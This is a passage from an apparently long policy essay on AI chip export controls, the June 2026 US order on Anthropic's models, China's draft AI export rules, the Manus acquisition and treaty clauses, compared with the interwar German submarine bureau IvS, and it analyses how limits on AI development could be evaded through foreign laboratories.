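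In *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*, published on 3 December, Gonzalez (2026) reported on the rule for an audience of corporate compliance staff. It is too early to judge how well the rule works, because the deadline for existing data centres is more than two months away.

### Why the gaps stayed open

The gap for cloud computing lasted four years after the first chip controls, although BIS's published opinions had made it easy to find. A dispute within the US government was part of the reason. Commerce had drafted rules, including one to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and then shelved them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, but that Commerce had stood in the way.

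The announcement supports this account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in such documents.) BIS normally drafts its own rules and asks other departments for comments. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official at the Council on Foreign Relations, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the wording showed Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. Bessent had an interest in blaming another department and McGuire was interpreting a press release, but the shelved drafts also support the account.

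Nvidia also had a strong interest in keeping the controls loose. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump to allow some sales directly to China, arguing that American companies could hold back Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. By the same reasoning, Chinese developers who can rent Nvidia chips have less reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, and the revenue helps pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. British ministers tolerated warship exports before 1914 for similar reasons. But the argument is weaker if the main aim is to slow China's AI development, because rented chips help Chinese developers immediately.

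Trade bargaining kept the ownership gap open. China's control over rare earths and other minerals gave it something to offer in return for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Washington probably found it easier to give up a new rule that few companies had adjusted to than to relax the older chip controls, although it also relaxed those somewhat. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register moved sales to China of H200-class chips, which are less advanced than Blackwell, to case-by-case review.

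Allied governments and the chip industry had also protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS satisfied them by dropping it but had no replacement ready, which caused the uncertainty over overseas subsidiaries.

### Do strict ownership rules cost too much?

Critics of the Affiliates Rule can cite burdens that BIS itself admitted when it introduced the rule. Exporters had been able to check a customer's name against a published list. Under the new rule that list was no longer complete, and they had to find out who owned each foreign customer, even in countries where such information is hard to obtain. They were also strictly liable, so BIS could penalise them for honest mistakes. An exporter who could not establish the ownership had to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception. Many would presumably give up the sale, perhaps to a foreign competitor.

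*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, estimates that the suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications in a year. At the bureau's figure of 29.7 minutes per application, that is only about 120 hours of work. But this leaves out the much larger job of checking customers who turn out to have no listed owner. The estimate also suggests that the benefits were modest, unless many exporters would have stopped selling to affected companies rather than apply for licences.

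A company can also get around an ownership threshold by reducing its stake to 49 per cent and relying on contracts for its influence, as Krupp did at Bofors. The red-flag guidance covers such cases only if the exporter notices the connection. The rule also gave China a reason to retaliate by restricting supplies of minerals that American industry needs.

Some of these objections have reasonable answers. American companies already have to apply a 50 per cent rule under Treasury sanctions, so many have the staff and software to check ownership. The threat of retaliation is not specific to ownership rules, since China would probably object to any measure that affected as many of its companies. The old standard also has drawbacks, because BIS has to find and list each new subsidiary, while the listed parent can create another quickly and cheaply.

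The critics of the Affiliates Rule have the better case on advanced AI chips. The rule would add little there, because the headquarters and use tests already apply to most of the same buyers and the November rule requires suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers' ownership. Suspending the Affiliates Rule has also been a useful concession in trade talks. The critics' case is weaker for controlled goods that have no headquarters test. While the suspension lasts, a listed company can buy those goods through a new foreign subsidiary until BIS finds out and lists the subsidiary by name.

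## What limits on AI development would face from developers with labs abroad

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, already do research in several countries. Google DeepMind is based in London, while its parent company, Alphabet, is in California. Meta's Paris laboratory, which opened in 2015, did much of the work on the first Llama language model in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, have researchers in London and Zurich. The Chinese company ByteDance also has AI laboratories in Singapore and the United States.

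These offices do core technical work. When OpenAI opened its Zurich office in late 2024, it hired three well-known researchers from Google DeepMind's lab there, and all three had left for Meta by the following summer. They carried knowledge of how to train models between three American companies while working in Switzerland.

American developers have most of their largest known training sites in the United States, although in May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. Developers seldom disclose where they trained a model or which office did which part of the work. A government can easily find out that a foreign laboratory exists, but it would have more trouble finding out what the staff there are working on.

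Developers own these laboratories openly, not through front companies, and opened them mainly to hire people and be near customers. No treaty limits AI development, so there is none to evade. But if governments agreed on one, the foreign laboratories and data centres would already be in place, whereas Germany had to build most of its arrangements abroad after 1919.

### Evasion, relocation and buying abroad

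Foreign operations can weaken a limit in three ways, and the government that has to enforce the limit is different in each.

A state may use a firm abroad to escape a treaty. The German navy did this through IvS, paying for submarines and telling the bureau which types it wanted. Asking the German government to police IvS would have been pointless, so only the Dutch government or the Allies could have stopped it.

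A company may instead move work abroad to escape its own government's rules. That government then wants to enforce them, and it usually has some power over the company's owners, staff and remaining business.

A company may also obtain abroad what foreign suppliers are forbidden to sell it, as Chinese developers did by renting American chips in Southeast Asia. The company's own government has no reason to object, and enforcement falls to the supplier's government.

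From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a developer is evading its own government or helping that government evade a treaty. If an American developer moved a training run to Abu Dhabi to avoid a limit in American law, it would be escaping its own government. If the American government had signed a treaty and quietly encouraged the move, the case would resemble IvS. The building and chips would be the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to know who paid and who had been told.

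IvS is good evidence of what a determined state can do through a foreign company, but it gives little support to the idea that private companies will go abroad on their own to escape limits. This is because the three shipyards that owned the bureau asked to leave in 1925, when money was short, and the navy kept it going.

### The argument from history

The argument that foreign laboratories would undermine a limit on AI has four premises:

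1. Every limit has an outer edge, set by place, nationality, ownership or use.
2. The restricted work can move beyond that edge.
3. The results can come back.
4. The authorities will not notice, or will notice and not act.

All four held for IvS. They hold to different degrees for AI.

National laws plainly stop at the border, and even a treaty between the two leading countries would not bind developers elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. They guess that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement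 might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

The second premise is strong for research but weaker for training. IvS needed an office and about a dozen engineers. A team working on better training methods also needs chips for its experiments, but it can rent those and work almost anywhere. A large training run is much harder to place because it needs a large power supply and a great many chips, which come from very few suppliers. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, about 32,500 Nvidia H100 chips would need three months to perform 10^26 operations, the size at which California's main AI law starts to apply. The chips alone would draw more than 20 megawatts.

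Large data centres already exist outside the United States, and a developer that rents one can move a training run there by copying its code and data. The move might take weeks, whereas the submarine design firm IvS took three years to move from Kiel to The Hague. The developer's engineers could stay at home and connect remotely. American chip rules would do little to prevent such a move, because they are aimed at Chinese customers.

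A developer could also bring home the results of AI training far more easily than Germany brought home submarine experience. Germany benefited from IvS through tested drawings and practised engineers, over about a decade. A trained model is a file of weights. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in just over 20 minutes. The developer would not even need to transfer the file, since people at home can use a model that runs on servers abroad.

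A government could respond by banning the use of models trained in breach of a limit. Such a ban would work fairly well against products with millions of customers, but badly against a developer that used the model only internally, for example to speed up its own research.

The third premise is unnecessary for some limits. The Allies worried about Germany's strength, and a submarine built in Rotterdam for Turkey did not threaten them until the knowledge gained from it reached Germany. Scher and colleagues fear that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone, wherever it was built. If they are right, a laboratory in a country where the limit does not apply would defeat the limit's purpose even if none of its work ever returned to the developer's home country.

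The fourth premise is the most doubtful, and whether it holds depends on the government involved. By 1930 British officers knew that Germany was developing weapons abroad, and their government did nothing, but Britain was not the home state of the companies doing the work. Two cases from 2026 show what the United States and China could do to AI companies when they wanted to act.

### The American order against Anthropic

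On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. According to a Reuters report on the letter, carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safety controls. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

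Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the US order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence for certain dealings. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

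The order's legal grounds are open to challenge. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two novel claims in the order. The department treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It also treated remote access as an export, contrary to its earlier opinions on cloud computing. A pending bill to give the department power over remote access suggests that legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

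On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. Within days he lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively, according to DW. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

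A home state can therefore act on a developer's worldwide business very quickly, without new legislation or even consultation among departments. An order of this kind would have cut off both a British researcher in Anthropic's London office and a customer in Beijing. Such an order would make it hard for an American developer to send its most advanced work to a foreign laboratory with local staff.

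Export controls are less useful against work that starts abroad, because they mainly apply to American goods, software and technology. If a British subsidiary trained a new model in Britain with its own staff, officials would have to show that enough American technology had gone into it for the controls to apply. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights directly.

Washington could instead order the parent company to make its subsidiary stop. American sanctions on Cuba already bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. These sanctions have caused long disputes with host states, and Canada and the European Union have laws that forbid companies to comply with some of them. A laboratory in London or Zurich could face contradictory orders in the same way.

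The order covered finished models, and the government that sent it wanted it to work. So the order is not evidence that a home state would stop a foreign laboratory if the state hoped to use the laboratory's results.

### What AI laws cover abroad

Current AI laws use different links to reach a developer's foreign affiliates, meaning companies tied to it by ownership.

| Law | Link to the company | Main gap for work abroad |
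|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supplying a model in the EU, wherever the supplier is | Research and testing before release |
| California's SB 53 | Training a very large model; affiliates' revenue counts | Enforcement against a firm with no presence in California |
| New York's RAISE Act | A model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Models kept out of the state |
| China's draft controls, October 2026 | Transferring listed technology abroad or deploying it there | Published technology and online access |

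Once a model is on the European market, the EU AI Act applies almost regardless of where the developer's laboratory is. A company in California or Singapore that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU has the same duties as a French one, and usually has to appoint a representative there. But the Act does not generally cover research before release, and it may never apply to a model that its developer uses only internally.

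SB 53, in force since January 2026, is harder to evade by moving work between affiliated companies. Its strictest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million, so a developer could not escape them by training its models in a foreign subsidiary with no sales. The law also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. California might struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no business in the state, but it could easily collect one from a parent in San Francisco.

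New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models developed elsewhere if they operate in the state, so a company that wants New York customers can't avoid the law by developing its models abroad.

The European and American laws mostly require documents, risk assessments and incident reports, and none caps how much computing power a developer may use for training. Moving a laboratory abroad would therefore save a developer some paperwork at most. No developer appears to have moved for this reason, but that is weak evidence of what developers would do under a cap.

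### China's draft controls on models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as part of a wider revision covering 40 technologies. The controls are meant to keep technology from leaving the country, not to slow its development, but they would also restrict what a Chinese developer could move to a laboratory or data centre abroad.

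*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents made for fields like defence. Other large models would need a licence if they met any one of several conditions. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, lists three: at least 10^26 operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The licence requirement would apply to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, transferring control of the company to foreigners, and installing an unpublished model on servers overseas.

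Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The American order of June, by contrast, treated online access as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry also promised simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. A subsidiary's data centre in Singapore would thus face easier licensing than a foreign buyer.

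The largest gap is the exemption for technology already in the public domain. According to 荣, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and unpublished weights, so the controls would apply to it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also exceed the threshold, but their open versions could be exported freely. A developer could escape the controls by publishing a model's weights, after which no one could control the model. The ministry presumably accepts this because open models have won Chinese companies customers around the world.

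Public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules are issued. According to an account affiliated with state television, cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October.

### Manus: a company that moved

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The agent ran on other companies' models, so Butterfly Effect was not a frontier developer. That April the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at $500 million.

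Manus moved to Singapore in July 2025, which Caixin Global (2026) attributes to American pressure. The company laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), and 荣 reports that its core employees went to Singapore with the headquarters. Meta bought the company on 29 December for about $2 billion.

Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw the deal. Its statement was one line long (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). The Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the decision unexpected.

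Meta complied, and from the beginning of June it shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would operate as an independent company again and delete some user data created since the purchase, according to Alliance News' *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

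The agency had blocked Meta, an American company, from buying Manus, a Singaporean one, and it is not obvious how Chinese law applied to the deal. A lawyer quoted by Caixin Global argued that some of Manus's technology, such as software that learns users' preferences, was on China's list of restricted exports, though he saw difficulties with the evidence. Meta probably obeyed for commercial reasons as much as legal ones, since Chinese exporters buy a great deal of advertising from it.

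Beijing had let the company leave in July 2025 and acted only when an American company bought it. This suggests that officials objected more to the American ownership than to the move. 荣 quotes a Chinese research institute's scornful term for such moves, roughly "going abroad by way of a bath", and describes the Singapore company as a shell. That seems unfair to a business with staff and customers there. IvS also began as a foreign company in name only, with its people working elsewhere, and became a real engineering firm once they moved.

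The reversal also had limits. Manus became independent again but did not go back to being a Beijing company. Its staff had worked inside Meta for about five months before they lost access. Meta could return the shares and delete data, but its engineers would still know whatever Manus's staff had taught them. Krupp's engineers likewise took their experience home from Bofors when Sweden ended the partnership in 1935.

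China then made it harder for others to follow. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. They let the authorities undo completed deals on security grounds and, according to Nation Thailand, require companies to get approval before exporting restricted goods, technologies, services or related data. The law firm Zhong Lun's review, *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, explains that the rules extend technology controls to transfers made as part of a foreign investment. A company setting up a Singapore subsidiary would now need permission to give it restricted know-how, even if it sold nothing to a customer.

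### Clauses on controlled companies

Several remedies in published proposals would apply to foreign laboratories, and IvS is a useful test of each.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids each party to develop superintelligence "by any means", which would bind a government that acted through a foreign company. It also requires parties to prevent such work "within their borders and jurisdictions", but it is unclear whether a state's jurisdiction includes a subsidiary that its companies own in another country. Negotiators would do better to mention such subsidiaries explicitly.

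The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 addresses part of this problem by requiring each member state to make the forbidden activities a crime for its own citizens anywhere in the world. The requirement does not extend in the same terms to companies that those citizens own abroad. An AI treaty could also cover any company that a member state or its firms control, and could count funding and direction as control, since a shareholding test would miss many arrangements.

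Such a clause would have removed Germany's best legal excuse and made it easier to write a protest, but it would not have closed the office in The Hague. Nobody could have cited the words "in Germany" to defend submarines that the German navy paid for in Cádiz, and Hans Techel, the office's chief designer, would have been breaking German law. However, Germany would have had to enforce that law against a company its own navy was funding. The Allies would also have needed proof of this funding, which the navy had hidden behind a firm with an accountant's name.

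A law covering foreign subsidiaries would do more where a company moves work abroad against its government's wishes. If American law covered the subsidiaries a company controls, a San Francisco developer would gain little by training models in Abu Dhabi unless the developer itself moved, along with its owners and senior staff.

### Duties on host states

A duty on the host state would have hindered IvS more. The draft treaty requires a government to stop forbidden work on its territory, whoever owns the company doing it. If the Netherlands had accepted such a duty for German submarine design, it would have had to find out who owned IvS and close it. The work could then have moved to Spain or Finland, unless they had accepted the same duty.

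The Dutch had no reason to accept the Versailles naval limits. Scher and colleagues try to give countries a reason to join an AI agreement by offering members access to AI infrastructure and denying it to everyone else. Only members could own or operate the chips needed for large-scale AI, and countries that built dangerous systems anyway would face sanctions. In extreme cases, members could disrupt those projects by other means, which would risk a serious conflict.

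Withholding components from the Netherlands in 1925 would have had little effect, because German firms could supply engines, batteries and periscopes themselves. Withholding chips is a more effective way to limit AI development, because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. It will become less effective if China's chipmakers catch up or if developers learn to train capable models with much less computing power.

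Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council would have to approve challenge inspections unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China. If either country secretly backed a laboratory in a third country, it could block an inspection there. By contrast, Article 213 of the Treaty of Versailles allowed the League's Council to order an investigation by majority vote, although it never did. The draft does support separate intelligence work by both countries, so the other could still gather information about the laboratory after a veto.

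### Registers of chips and data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which owners would record the location of each AI chip and update the entry after a sale. A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further. It would forbid anyone to keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

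An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about five years to reach the banned level, so it could not do much harm. But it could pass the lower level in about 18 days, so small unapproved runs would be easy to hide.

The margin would also shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years the hidden cluster could do in about ten weeks what would have taken it five years at the start. Scher and colleagues would restrict research because otherwise the register would have to cover smaller and smaller machines, and eventually ordinary computers.

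A register of shipyards would have given the Allies little information about IvS that they could not find in Dutch newspapers. A register of submarine engines, backed by inspectors in Kiel, would have been far more useful because it could have exposed the navy's store of U-boat parts. Neither register would have detected design work done by a dozen engineers with drawing boards.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes shared export controls on chips but warns that a country could later decide to break them. Registers have the same problem. Germany no longer had to hide its submarines once it had openly renounced the treaty's military limits. A register can give the other members warning, but this is useful only if they are ready to act in the time it gives them.

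### Rules on staff and know-how

IvS depended more on people than on equipment, so a rule about people would have hurt it most. Article 179 did not clearly cover civilian designers. If it had required Germany to report where its submarine designers worked, the Allies could have started with a short list of names in Kiel and seen about a dozen of those designers leave together for The Hague in 1925.

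Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict. Inspectors would interview some of them, and governments would protect employees who reported violations. Lohmann's accounts became public similarly, when a former director of his film company talked to a journalist. But the Weimar courts treated revealing secret rearmament as treason, and in 1931 they convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky over an article on the secret air force. If a government is running the scheme itself, legal protection does little for informants unless they can report to someone outside its reach.

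Part of the American order of June 2026 barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models without a licence. A treaty could go further and limit where researchers may work and what they may discuss, but democratic governments would find it hard to defend such limits on people who had done nothing wrong.

Such limits would also be less reliable for AI than for submarines. Tens of thousands of researchers are far harder to follow than a few dozen designers, and a researcher in San Francisco can help a team in Zurich without travelling. Inspectors could discover that help through interviews only if they knew whom to ask. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, the number of researchers at a laboratory will also become a worse measure of how much restricted work it is doing.
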